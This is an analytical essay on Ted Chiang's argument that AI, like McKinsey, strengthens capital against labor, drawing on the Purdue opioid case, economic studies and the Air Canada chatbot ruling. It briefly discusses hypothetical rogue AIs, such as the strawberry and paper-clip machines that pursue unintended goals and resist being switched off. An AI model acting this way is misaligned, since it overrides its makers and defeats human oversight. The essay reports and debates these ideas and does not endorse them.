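# Ted Chiang's "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?" and the argument that AI serves capital against labor

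## What Chiang argued

In *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?*, published in The New Yorker in May 2023, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared artificial intelligence to McKinsey & Company, the best-known management consultancy, which advises executives on strategy, organization and costs. Chiang (2023) called AI a threat because it helps the owners of wealth in an already unequal contest with the people who work for them. He was much less worried about machines that might one day form goals of their own.

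Chiang is known mainly for his fiction. A 2023 TIME profile described him as perhaps the most celebrated living science fiction author. Cai (2023), in the Vanity Fair interview *We Have Built a Giant Treadmill That We Can’t Get Off*, counted four Hugo and four Nebula awards, the genre's main prizes, from only about eighteen stories in three decades. He has published two collections, in 2002 and 2019, and one of the stories became the film "Arrival" (Ezra Klein, *Best Of* edition of his New York Times podcast).

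The argument uses terms from economics and AI risk. Capital means the owners of companies and other productive assets, and the wealth they hold in them. Labor means people who live mainly by selling their work, and the organizations that bargain for them. The labor share is the fraction of a firm's or country's income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. It falls if companies replace workers with AI and the owners keep the savings. Shareholder value is the financial return to a company's owners, when managers treat it as their goal. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A rogue AI is a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and resists correction.

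### From Silicon Valley's fears to capitalism

Chiang had been moving towards this position for years. In his 2000 story "Seventy-Two Letters", an inventor wants to solve social problems with labor-saving robots, and a craftsman suggests that shorter hours or better working conditions would be simpler.

He brought a similar suspicion to AI in December 2017, when BuzzFeed News asked a group of writers about the forces that had shaped the year. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) discussed capitalism and the technology industry's fear of superintelligence. He started from an example of Elon Musk's, which New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022) quotes at length. An AI assigned to pick strawberries redesigns itself to do the job better, concludes that it should cover the whole planet with strawberry fields, and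 destroys civilization as a side effect. Chiang observed that this imaginary machine does what every tech startup wishes it could do, growing exponentially and crushing its competitors until it has a monopoly. He argued that nothing in the concept of superintelligence requires this, and that one could as easily imagine a kindly genie or a mathematician absorbed in theorems that no human can follow.

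He also found it odd that people imagined an AI that could solve problems beyond any human but couldn't step back and ask whether its plan was a good idea. He then realized that corporations fit this description. The people who run them are capable of such insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it, and they learn to let the market determine what is good instead of judging for themselves. He concluded that technologists who feared superintelligence had made "a devil in their own image", a phrase that Salon's *Ted Chiang examines how Silicon Valley has become its own worst nightmare* (2017) highlighted. Chiang himself was worried about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon.

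This is a weak argument about whether superintelligence is dangerous, because it explains why Musk finds a story believable without showing whether the story is true. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made this objection within a month, in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). Chiang did offer one technical reason for calm. AlphaGo Zero, a program, had become the world's best Go player by playing against itself, but its methods were of no use for physical tasks such as cooking scrambled eggs in someone's kitchen. That was a remark about the AI of 2017, though, and was no reason to think the limit would last.

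Chiang made a fuller case in March 2021, in a New Yorker essay called "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". He argued against the intelligence explosion, the idea that an AI able to design a slightly better AI would start an endless chain of better designs. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, reports that Chiang finds the idea less plausible as one examines its hidden assumptions. The Mac Observer's *The Singularity* relays his comparison with the ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the definition of God alone. Presumably both arguments go wrong by defining something impressive and then treating the definition as evidence.

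Chiang also questioned how far anyone can optimize a system for every possible situation at once, including situations nobody has met before. Some improvement is possible, but an intelligence explosion requires almost unlimited improvement. He held that recursive self-improvement does happen, but in human civilization as a whole, not in individuals. In *Until Its Time Comes*, de Vries mostly accepted this last claim, but he thought one faulty assumption undermined the essay as a whole.

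If the argument is right, it rules out unlimited self-improvement. AI could still get well past human ability by slower means, with people doing much of the improving.

In the same month, as Locus' *Blinks* (2021) records, Chiang was a guest on Klein's podcast. He said there that most fears about AI, and about technology in general, are "best understood as fears about capitalism". In the transcript in *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*, a post on the blog kottke.org, Chiang thought people would fear a new technology much less if the whole world worked roughly as Denmark does, with universal health care, child care for everyone, perhaps free college and some kind of basic income. Companies lay people off to reduce their costs, he argued, and no technology is inherently about putting people out of work. He did not claim that every technology would become benign in such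 a world, only that people could weigh its merits and drawbacks without having to ask how a corporation would use it against them.

The thought experiment keeps the technology the same and changes the economy. If the fear mostly disappears, the economy was its source. That seems a fair test for the fear of losing one's job. It is less clear how social benefits such as Danish child care would reassure someone worried about rogue AI, so there Chiang has to rely on his separate argument against self-improving machines.

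### The consultancy metaphor

Chiang's 2023 essay *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* gives an account of how AI causes harm. It begins with metaphors, because people rely on them to understand new things and a bad one can mislead. A common metaphor for AI is the genie of fairy tales, who grants wishes in ways the wisher did not want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, to illustrate an AI that does what people tell it to do instead of what they want. Chiang thinks the story is a warning about greed, and that readers miss its point if they take it as advice to word their wishes carefully.

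The moral a reader draws determines what kind of problem AI is. If the lesson is to word wishes carefully, the problem is a misunderstanding between a person and a machine, and engineers can fix it by building a machine that grasps what people mean. But if the lesson is about greed, the problem is the wish itself, and a genie that understood it perfectly would only grant it faster. Chiang told Cai that personifying things makes it easy to tell a dramatic story, whereas what people now call AI is more like a system. He said stories about bureaucracies crushing people exist, but they are harder to write and less visceral.

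Chiang instead compares AI to a management consultancy such as McKinsey, which he notes works with ninety per cent of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest American companies by revenue. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, used McKinsey to find ways to "turbocharge" sales during the opioid epidemic, and Chiang thinks social media companies use machine learning in a similar way to keep people scrolling. He also likens AI's promise of a cheap substitute for employees to the way McKinsey and similar firms helped normalize mass layoffs as a means of raising share prices and executive pay, which he says contributed to the destruction of the American middle class.

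Chiang also counts escape from accountability among the most valuable services a consultancy sells, in a passage reproduced in *Imagining an Alternative to AI-Supercharged Capitalism*, another post on kottke.org. Managers who already know what they want to do can hire consultants and then say they followed independent, expert advice. He borrows a former McKinsey employee's description of the firm as "capital's willing executioners". Companies now use software for the same purpose, saying they are only following "the algorithm", although they commissioned it.

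Chiang thought the AI of 2023, which he called rudimentary, was already good enough to serve as an excuse of this kind. An excuse only has to sound authoritative, while a feed has to hold people's attention and a substitute for an employee has to do at least some of the job.

### Obedient machines and principled ones

Chiang asks whether anything could keep AI from becoming another McKinsey, and he splits the question because people use "A.I." in two senses. In the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), one sense is a broad set of technologies that vendors market to companies as a way to cut costs. The problem is then how to stop those technologies from doing capital's dirty work. The other sense is a semi-autonomous program that solves problems people set for it, and the problem is how to prevent it from helping corporations in ways that make people's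 lives worse.

In discussing the semi-autonomous program, Chiang takes up a concern of AI safety writers, the researchers and commentators who focus mainly on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, including rogue AI. He supposes that engineers succeed in building the AI they hope for, one that obeys humans entirely and keeps checking that it has not misread its instructions. Such software, he says, could easily do as much harm as McKinsey has. McKinsey's work for Purdue did harm even though the consultants understood what the company wanted.

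Chiang doubts that engineers can prevent harm by building an AI that turns down harmful requests and offers only solutions that are good for society. He argues that it will always be possible to build one that puts shareholder value above everything else, and he expects most companies to prefer it to one "constrained by your principles". In the same way, anyone could found a consulting firm that gives only benign advice, but the Fortune 100 would keep hiring McKinsey because its advice does more for shareholder value.

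This claim is about which products survive in a market. It holds where refusal costs the buyer money and another vendor will sell a product that does not refuse. It would fail under a law that bound every vendor, or one that punished buyers for the harm regardless of which product they used. The argument is therefore a reason not to rely on the scruples of individual AI companies, but it does not settle what governments could achieve. This is consistent with the rest of the essay, where Chiang looks to public policy for the remedy.

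### The machine nobody can turn off

Chiang uses "capitalism" in slightly different ways. In one place he describes it as a relationship between capital and labor in which private individuals with money profit from the effort of others. Elsewhere, in a sentence that NAB Amplify quotes, he criticizes the concentration of wealth in fewer and fewer hands, which he says may or may not be intrinsic to capitalism but characterizes it today. The relationship exists wherever there are private employers, while the concentration of wealth is a trend that governments could in principle reverse. Most of his practical conclusions depend only on the claim that wealth is becoming more concentrated.

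NAB Amplify also reports that Chiang is not convinced AI endangers humanity by developing goals of its own and preventing people from turning it off. In a well-known thought experiment, a manufacturing AI whose only goal is to make paper clips converts the entire planet into them. *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* describes a different doomsday, in which corporations equipped with AI ruin the environment and the working class in pursuit of shareholder value. Chiang writes that capitalism "will do whatever it takes to prevent us from turning it off", and that its most successful weapon has been to keep people from considering any alternative.

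Chiang made similar points in his interviews that year. He told Cai that no one had built software smarter than humans, and that people had instead created "vast systems of control", an economy like a treadmill that they could leave only if they all agreed to. He told TIME that a computer able to make itself superintelligent was a good idea for a story, and that it was jarring to hear people discuss it as something about to happen. In these remarks he expresses his doubt more than he argues for it; the argument is in his 2021 essay. He was also describing the software of 2023, so the remarks cannot establish what later software will do.

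In June 2026, Chiang returned to the subject of AI minds with an essay in The Atlantic arguing that language models are not conscious. *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word* (Toohey, 2026) summarizes his argument that a language model writing a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan does not create two conscious people, and that the helpful chatbot users talk to is the same sort of fictional character. This bears only indirectly on rogue AI, since a system could pursue goals its makers did not intend without being conscious.

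### Luddites and progress

One defense of AI holds that mass automation will force governments to look after everyone, for instance through a universal basic income, a regular payment to each citizen. Chiang compares this to accelerationism, the view that capitalism can't be reformed and that the way past it is to worsen its worst tendencies until it breaks down. He likens the strategy to voting for Donald Trump in the hope of creating a better world. He warns that things can get very bad and stay bad for a long time, and nobody knows how long. He also imagines a machine that turns toxic waste into food. Producing toxic waste would be harmless if such a machine existed, but the possibility of inventing one does not excuse producing the waste now. Chiang argues that people should therefore assess AI in today's economy, with its imbalance between capital and labor, rather than in an imagined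 one with a basic income.

Chiang answers the charge of being a Luddite by defending the original Luddites, the English workers who broke textile machinery in the 1810s. Their wages were falling while factory owners' profits and food prices were rising. They also objected to unsafe conditions, child labor and shoddy goods that hurt the whole trade's reputation. By his account, they spared the machines of owners who paid their workers well. They attacked machinery to get the owners' attention, and they wanted economic justice. Chiang would ask anyone who uses "Luddite" as an insult whether the person they are attacking is really against technology or in favor of economic justice, and whether they themselves want to improve people's lives or only to increase the private accumulation of capital.

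Chiang thinks "Luddite" works as an insult because people conflate technology with capitalism, and capitalism with progress, so a critic of capitalism seems to oppose all three. He wants to separate these ideas. He argues that progress hardly deserves the name if it doesn't improve working people's lives, and he sees little point in efficiency when the savings go only to shareholders. In his view, a person can like technology and still object to uses of it that benefit shareholders over workers.

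Chiang's evidence comes from the United States since 1980, a period that covers the personal computer and the internet. Output per person almost doubled, while median household income lagged far behind. Chiang infers that the new technology mostly enriched the top one per cent of the top one per cent. The gap alone does not show this, since gains spread across the whole upper half of households would also leave the median behind. His more cautious conclusion, that better technology does not automatically raise the general standard of living, is better supported. He adds that it can do so only where economic policies distribute the benefits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted this in *AI 11 in search of a moat* and replied that it was a case for redistribution, not against AI.

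Chiang closes by arguing that the people who build AI tend to treat it as a magical problem solver because they want to avoid the hard work of addressing inequality, especially questioning whether more technology is always better. He allowed that employees of AI companies may be entirely sincere, but reminded Cai of Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make people understand something when their salary depends on not understanding it.

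### The argument as premises

Chiang wrote an essay and not a proof, so any reconstruction involves some choices. His case comes to roughly this:

1. Factual: companies have hired management consultancies to raise shareholder value, and the results include mass layoffs and the harder selling of an addictive drug.
2. Factual: managers use consultants, and now algorithms, to escape blame for what they wanted to do anyway.
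3. Factual: since 1980 the gains from information technology in the United States have gone mostly to the very rich.
4. Prediction: companies will use more capable AI for the same ends, above all to cut the cost of labor.
5. Prediction: neither obedient AI nor AI with scruples will prevent this, because most companies will buy whatever does most for shareholder value.
6. Prediction: without new economic policies, the income of the typical household will not rise because of AI.
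7. Prediction: AI is unlikely to develop goals of its own and resist shutdown.
8. Value judgment: better lives for people who work matter more than the private accumulation of capital.
9. Value judgment: people should judge a technology by its effects in the economy they have, not in one they hope for.

Chiang concluded that the chief danger of AI is that it strengthens capital against labor, and that the remedy is changing economic policy more than making AI systems behave better.

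Chiang's claim that companies' use of AI is the chief danger depends on his doubt about rogue AI. Without that doubt, his other points could still support a serious charge against the way companies use AI, but both dangers might be real, and the essay would give no basis for ranking them. His turn to economic policy depends heavily on his prediction about what companies will buy. If that prediction is wrong, a well-designed product could solve part of the problem he leaves to politics. He uses the history of consultancies as evidence for his predictions, treating what companies have paid consultants to do as his best guide to what they will want from AI.

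Chiang has since made the claim stronger. On October 30, 2026, the novelist Charlie Jane Anders, in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*, asked him about a definition he had quoted on a panel, from a 2024 essay by Ali Alkhatib, of AI as "an ideological project" to move authority and autonomy away from individuals and towards centralized power. Chiang found the definition useful because promoters of AI call it just a tool, like a hammer, while insisting that it will transform the world as hammers do not. He then returned to the McKinsey essay's question of whether AI can do anything besides "sharpen the knife blade of capitalism". He said it is very easy to see how AI helps capital against labor, and very hard to see how it could help labor against capital. His 2023 argument, about what companies will buy, had left open the possibility that workers and unions could in principle use the same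 tools for themselves.

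## What consultancies do to workers and to responsibility

Chiang's comparison depends on two claims about consultancies: that they help owners at workers' expense, and that they give managers someone else to blame.

### A former consultant's charges

Chiang found the phrase "capital's willing executioners" in *McKinsey & Company*, a 2019 essay in Current Affairs. Garrison Lovely, a former McKinsey consultant who has since written about AI, published the essay anonymously and later put his name to it. In Obsolete's *Has McKinsey Tried To Kill Me Yet?*, he explained that he had been afraid to attack such a powerful former employer in public.

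Lovely mainly argues that McKinsey always takes management's side. Executives choose the consultants and pay their fees, so the consultants will look for savings anywhere except in executive bonuses. In the 1950s, McKinsey's Arch Patton found that workers' wages had risen faster than managers', and he built a business on helping executives justify larger paychecks. When asked in the 1980s how he felt about his legacy, Patton answered, "Guilty." The firm's founder, James O. McKinsey, left in 1935 to run a client, the department store chain Marshall Field, where his cost-cutting eliminated 1,200 jobs. Lovely also quotes the writer Duff McDonald, who suggested that McKinsey may have prompted more layoffs than any other entity in corporate history.

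He adds that outsiders with data give executives cover for cuts they might not otherwise have made, and that McKinsey profits from its clients' successes without bearing the losses when they fail. McKinsey survived the collapse of Enron, an energy company it had advised closely, while Enron's accountants, Arthur Andersen, went out of business. Consultants also resell what they learn about one company to its competitors as anonymous "best practices", and executives who are unsure what to do copy companies that seem successful.

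Lovely is a good witness to McKinsey's culture, but the projects he describes working on were for a federal agency and a correctional facility. His material on corporate layoffs comes mostly from published histories, and he concedes that some of the companies would have failed without mass layoffs. He also says that people's views of McKinsey will depend largely on their views of capitalism, which is a good reason to be careful with this kind of evidence.

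Karabell (2023), in *Friend of the Devil*, made a harsher complaint about *When McKinsey Comes to Town*, a book-length exposé by the New York Times reporters Walt Bogdanich and Michael Forsythe. He thought they mostly argued by association, treating McKinsey as guilty because it had worked for clients that did objectionable things. In his view, a world without McKinsey would look much like the present one. But he did not extend this defense to its work for Purdue Pharma, which he called an unambiguous case of putting profit before people.

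### The Purdue case

McKinsey carried out 75 projects for Purdue between 2004 and 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations into McKinsey* (2024). It kept working for Purdue after 2007, when a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to falsely marketing OxyContin as less addictive than other pain medications. In 2010 Purdue introduced a version of OxyContin that was harder to abuse, and sales began to fall, largely because doctors were writing fewer prescriptions for people who abused the drug.

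In 2013 Purdue hired McKinsey to find ways to raise revenue quickly. The consultants advised it to market more intensively to "High Value Prescribers", some of whom were prescribing opioids for unsafe or medically unnecessary uses. Consultants also went along on sales visits, and one noted meeting a pharmacist who had a gun and was shaking. McKinsey told Purdue that hundreds of millions of dollars were at stake. The plan slowed the decline in sales.

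In December 2024 McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to settle the federal investigations. Prosecutors charged its American subsidiary with conspiring to misbrand prescription drugs and with obstruction of justice, but deferred the case for five years and will drop it if McKinsey keeps to the terms. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2024), McKinsey accepted responsibility and agreed that the stated facts were true. The agreement also lists $989.9 million in earlier settlements over the same work, including $642.4 million to the fifty states, five territories and Washington, D.C. The settlements total about $1.64 billion, roughly seventeen times the $93.5 million that Purdue paid in fees. McKinsey (2024) said it was "deeply sorry" and should not have done the work. Martin Elling, a former senior partner, was sentenced to six months in prison for obstructing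 justice (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Senior Partner at McKinsey & Company Sentenced*, 2025).

The case supports Chiang's point about obedient advisers, but it isn't evidence about labor, because the victims were patients. It also shows that a consultancy can face penalties for its advice, although the department had never before held one criminally responsible for advice that led to a client's crime.

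### What happened at Belgian firms

Consultancies keep their client lists secret, so researchers have had little chance to find out what usually happens to workers after the consultants arrive. In *What Does Consulting Do?*, Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025) identified clients from Belgian tax records for 2002 to 2023, in which firms must report their yearly sales to each business customer. They studied the ten largest strategy consultancies and left out the big accounting firms, whose consulting they could not separate from audit and tax work.

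They defined a consulting event as a year in which a firm spent at least €50,000 on these consultancies and at least three times its average over the previous three years. They followed 296 firms from four years before each firm's first event to four years after it. On average, these firms spent about €600,000 more on consulting in the event year, or 3% of their wage bill.

The economists compared clients with firms that never hired any of the ten. Because clients are much larger than the typical Belgian firm, the economists weighted the non-clients so that the group followed the same path as the clients before the event. They took any later gap between the two groups as the estimated effect of consulting.

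Labor productivity, measured as value added per worker, rose by 3.6% on average over the five years starting with the event. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for goods and services. Average wages rose by 2.7%. Employment fell by about 2.5%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Dismissals rose slightly, while clients relied less on temporary agency workers and closed no more sites than the comparison firms did. Profitability barely changed. Bijnens and colleagues found no fall in the labor share and concluded that their results count against rent-shifting, which means moving income from workers to owners or managers without producing more.

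This is the best evidence so far on what consultants ordinarily do, and it fits poorly with Chiang's argument. It rules out large losses for workers more convincingly than small ones. The labor share is roughly pay per worker divided by value added per worker, so if wages rise by 2.7% and productivity by 3.6%, a share of 65% falls to about 64.4%. A study of 296 firms could easily miss a change that small. The productivity estimate also has a wide margin of error, from almost zero to about 7%.

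A company can also raise its average wage without giving anyone a raise, by dismissing its lowest-paid staff. Bijnens and colleagues could not rule out that such changes in staffing explain part of the result. Top executives in Belgium are typically paid as outside contractors, so their pay did not inflate the wage figures. This also means the figures cannot show whether executives gained more than their employees, which is part of what Chiang and Lovely allege.

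The design has limits too. Firms chose whether to hire consultants, and those that did may already have been about to change in other ways. Economists usually check for this by comparing the two groups' earlier trends, but here the weighting made those trends parallel, so the check could not fail. The data also come from one small country, while Chiang was writing about the United States.

### Managers with business degrees

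Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025), in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, studied chief executives rather than consultants, and their results are much closer to what Chiang would expect. They looked at about 1,300 publicly listed American firms and 2,366 Danish firms that appointed a chief executive with a business degree for the first time. They compared these with firms whose chief executives never had one, allowing for differences in industry, size and region.

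Within five years, wages at the American firms were 6% lower than at the comparison firms, and wages at the Danish firms were 3% lower. The labor share was down by 5 percentage points in the United States and 3 in Denmark. At most of these firms, pay kept growing, but more slowly. Profits rose even though output, investment and employment did not improve. Owners gained without the firms producing more, which fits the definition of rent-shifting.

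Boards choose their chief executives, so this study also has a selection problem, but the economists could do more to address it. The two groups of firms had been on similar paths before the appointment, and the method did not guarantee that result. The findings were similar when the previous chief executive had retired or, in Denmark, died, which makes it less likely that boards had brought in a business graduate to deal with a crisis. The American labor share figure is the least certain because the economists had no American data on value added. They estimated it by converting a 1.7-point fall in wages as a share of sales.

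Acemoglu and colleagues also examined what happened to wages when foreign demand for a Danish firm's exports rose for reasons outside its control. A 10% rise in value added per worker raised wages by 1.7% under managers without business degrees, but had no effect on them under managers with business degrees. They attribute the difference to what business schools teach, above all that managers should put shareholder value first. As evidence, they show that annual reports under managers with business degrees emphasize shareholder value and leanness more than their predecessors' reports did. This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than the wage figures.

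The Belgian results are compatible with the American and Danish ones. A consulting project usually lasts less than a year, and the same managers are still in charge when it ends. If those managers already put shareholders first, hiring consultants may do little to change how the firm divides its income, but a new chief executive can change how the firm sets pay for years. Consultants might well help a company produce more while its managers decide who gets the gains.

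The country probably also matters. The wage effect was smaller in Denmark than in the United States, even after Acemoglu and colleagues adjusted for the smaller size of Danish firms, so a mild result in Belgium is a poor guide to what American consultancies have done.

### Did consultancies make layoffs normal?

Chiang's claim that consultancies helped normalize mass layoffs is broader than anything these studies measured. If he is right, companies that never hired a consultant would start laying off workers too, because executives, by Lovely's account, copy one another.

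A comparison between firms cannot detect this, because it subtracts whatever the two groups have in common. Suppose consultants persuade a whole country's executives that a healthy company regularly sheds staff. The consultants' clients cut 12% of their jobs, and all other firms cut 10%. The comparison would show an effect of about two percentage points and miss the other ten. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly note that their own estimates are lower bounds if business schools first spread ideas that other managers then took up. Another problem is that the Belgian data start in 2002, after the American wave of downsizing that Chiang has in mind.

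*How McKinsey Destroyed the Middle Class*, Daniel Markovits's 2020 article in The Atlantic, gives historical evidence for the broader claim. In the mid-twentieth century, large American companies trained their own staff, promoted from within and spread planning and coordination across many layers of employees. From the 1970s on, consultants targeted those layers in the name of shareholder value. McKinsey sold a method called "overhead value analysis", and one of its consultants, John Neuman, wrote that most of the savings came from cutting staff. Other consultants sold "reengineering", which GTE, Apple and Pacific Bell cited as a reason for downsizing. Profitable companies cut jobs as well as struggling ones, and the cuts peaked during the boom of the 1990s. Middle managers lost their jobs at nearly twice the rate of other workers.

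The timing of the cuts supports Chiang's argument, since companies fighting for survival would not have cut most in a boom. But at the same time, corporate raiders were attacking the same middle managers, unions were shrinking, and the doctrine of shareholder value was spreading through business schools. Nobody has separated the consultants' effect from the effects of these other causes. The consultants probably sped up the change and supplied methods for it, which is enough to justify Chiang's word "helped". It is not known whether American workers would have fared much better without the consultants, and Karabell may be right that they would not have.

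### Who takes the blame

Researchers who study consulting call the claim about blame the "legitimacy" view, which holds that outside authority makes it easier for managers to carry out what they have already decided. Bijnens and colleagues surveyed 70 academics and 37 current or former consultants, and found that 64% of the academics and 52% of the consultants agreed with this view. Only 10% of the consultants agreed that consultants usually come in to cut costs and move income from workers to managers and shareholders.

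Half the consultants accepted the legitimacy view, which is striking because it implies that clients often pay them for advice they don't need. However, the survey described the role as helping to "implement tough decisions", which a consultant could take as a compliment. The responses are also opinions, which are hard to test against business records. If managers hire consultants to justify cuts they have already planned, the cuts will follow the consultants' arrival whether or not the consultants made any difference.

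Chiang thinks companies now use software in the same way. At least one company has tried this in a legal dispute and lost. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. This was wrong. Air Canada did not give the discount after travel, and the correct policy was on another page of its website. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within days and got no refund.

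Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online tribunal for small disputes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because it amounted to saying that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site.

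The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly given misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information and lost money. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all of this. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which interest and fees brought to C$812.02.

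The decision is a modest precedent. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and the airline never explained why it should not be liable or how its chatbot worked. The tribunal is also not a court (Business Law Today). Steve Hedley called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial in an email exchange among lawyers (Daly 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*), though he expected many similar cases. Sookman (2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*) saw it as a small step from earlier law, which already dealt with liability for pre-programmed tools.

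The principle that a company cannot shed a duty by handing the task to software is still sound. But Moffatt was a customer with a legal claim, which workers who lose their jobs often lack. American employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so a manager there who blames an algorithm for layoffs usually has no liability to escape. The manager is offering the excuse to employees and the press, and no tribunal will rule on whether it is valid.

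## Left and labor critics, and what AI has done to workers so far

### Who cited the essay

The security technologist Bruce Schneier called Chiang's essay excellent on his blog, Schneier on Security, on May 12, 2023. One commenter there agreed that better AI can't solve the problem, because people will always be willing to make worse AI. Another complained that Chiang offered nothing anyone could act on and wrote as if nobody could be both a worker and a shareholder.

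Pensions and savings plans give many employees a stake in profits, but someone who loses a €40,000 salary and gains €400 in dividends is still much worse off. Chiang's argument only requires that most people get far more of their income from work than from what they own.

Damiani (June 2023), in *Critical Readings in AI*, put the essay first in a reading list on generative AI and labor. His summary highlighted Chiang's comparison of AI to consultants and the argument that AI helps companies escape accountability. Damiani also cautioned that he disagreed with some of the works on the list.

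In *Why We Fear AI*, Blix and Glimmer (2025) drew on Chiang's 2021 remark that fears about AI are really fears about capitalism, and asked whose fears these were. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, calls AI an existential risk and has funded companies that use it in weapons. He is more likely to use technology against others than to have it used against him, so he and a union member must fear different things.

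In their first chapter, Blix and Glimmer read the paper clip story as a story about capital, much as Chiang read the strawberry story in 2017. They add that executives don't stop to ask whether their plans are good because a chief executive who delivers less than the expected profit soon loses the job to someone who will deliver it. This improves on Chiang's account of corporations, but as an argument about superintelligence it has the same weakness as his.

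### Similar arguments from other critics

The journalist Naomi Klein (2023) made a similar case in *AI machines aren’t ‘hallucinating’. But their makers are*, published in the Guardian within days of Chiang's essay. She thought the executives who promised that AI would end poverty and solve climate change were the ones hallucinating. Klein accepted that AI could do a lot of good in an economy organized to meet human needs, but in the present one she expected "further dispossession". In a passage quoted by the blogger Willison (2023), she predicted that people whose work AI could plausibly do would be "staring into the abyss" rather than free to become philosophers and artists, and that actual artists would be among the first to fall.

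This is close to Chiang's thought experiment about Denmark. Unlike Chiang, Klein also objects to how companies make AI. She accused the richest companies in history of seizing "the sum total of human knowledge" (quoted in Bjarnason, 2023). Chiang's comparison with McKinsey is about how companies use AI, so it would still apply if developers had paid for every word they trained on.

In *Why We Fear AI w/ Hagen Blix*, a podcast interview with Mak, the cognitive scientist Hagen Blix also started from the training data, comparing its use to the enclosure of a shared resource. He then turned to wages. His example of what he calls deskilling is machinists who could demand high pay because they could cut complicated metal parts very precisely. Once computer-controlled machine tools took over much of that work, employers no longer had to pay for the skill, even though the machinists still had it.

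Suppose a part takes an hour to make and the machinist earns $30 an hour. A machine that halves the time saves the employer $15 a part. A machine that lets the employer hire someone at $15 an hour saves the same amount. Blix argues that the two look identical on a balance sheet, so a company seeking profit has no reason to prefer the first. The difference matters to everyone else, because the first machine frees half an hour in which someone can make something else, while the second produces nothing extra and only shifts income from workers to the employer.

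Chiang mostly worries about layoffs, whereas Blix describes a loss that can happen even when everyone keeps their job. Machines usually cause some of both, which makes Blix's claim hard to test. Employers can also use AI to supervise people, and a passage from the book quoted in Working Library's *Why We Fear AI* lists this purpose alongside lower wages. Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026), by Garrison Lovely, reports workers' allegations that Amazon used algorithmic management to watch them and stifle union organizing.

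Cory Doctorow, another science fiction writer, thinks bosses will buy AI that lets them fire people whether or not it can do the work. He says AI companies promise investors that an employer will fire a worker, keep half the salary and pay the AI company the other half (quoted in Willison, 2025). In *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI*, Doctorow (2026) argues that what a machine does matters much less than whom it does it for and to. In his 2026 book, he tells critics to "switch from fighting technologies to fighting bosses" (quoted in Pennisi, *Errors, Not Hallucinations*).

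Doctorow calls the workers who remain "reverse centaurs". In McGuirk's *Cory Doctorow* (2026), an interview for the magazine Red Pepper, he explains that a centaur chooses a tool, such as a spell checker, while a reverse centaur serves a machine and steps in where it fails. Reverse centaurs gradually lose the ability to catch the machine's mistakes. Doctorow also thinks that talk of an all-powerful AI, even from worried critics, helps companies raise money. In Jacobin's *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), he adds that experts have had power because they could refuse to work for the rich, and that investors love a technology that lets them replace expertise with money.

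Doctorow's low opinion of AI is the weakest part of his case, since by late 2026 AI does a good deal of skilled work. Chiang's argument doesn't depend on AI being bad at its job, and gets stronger as AI improves. But Doctorow is right that an announcement can pay off before anyone knows whether the software works. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* describes a technology company whose stock rose nearly 25% after its chief executive laid off 40% of the staff in early 2026 and credited AI.

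Ali Alkhatib's 2024 definition of AI, which Chiang now quotes, goes further than any of these. In the passage that Anders reproduces, Alkhatib wants people to stop treating AI as a technology with political features and see it as "a political artifact through and through". But this settles by definition a question Chiang asked in 2023. If AI is a project to centralize power, a program that strengthened a union could not count as AI. The definition also fits badly with Chiang's defense of the Luddites, which relies on separating a technology from how owners use it.

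Butterick borrows a more testable idea from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who held that some technologies suit certain social arrangements and tend to bring them about. Winner's example was the mechanical tomato harvester, which favored large growers because only they could afford it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared.

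If price and access matter that much, cheap AI might help people who could never afford a lawyer or an accountant. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a user's behalf, could narrow inequality or widen it, depending on who has them, how good they are and how many each side can run. For example, a union could use an agent to go through a company's accounts before pay talks, but the company could use a thousand agents to prepare its reply.

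### What the Hollywood writers won

The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 began days before Chiang's essay appeared. The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, struck for 148 days, according to Rutgers. Members then approved a contract with 99% of the vote, Michigan Public (2023) reported.

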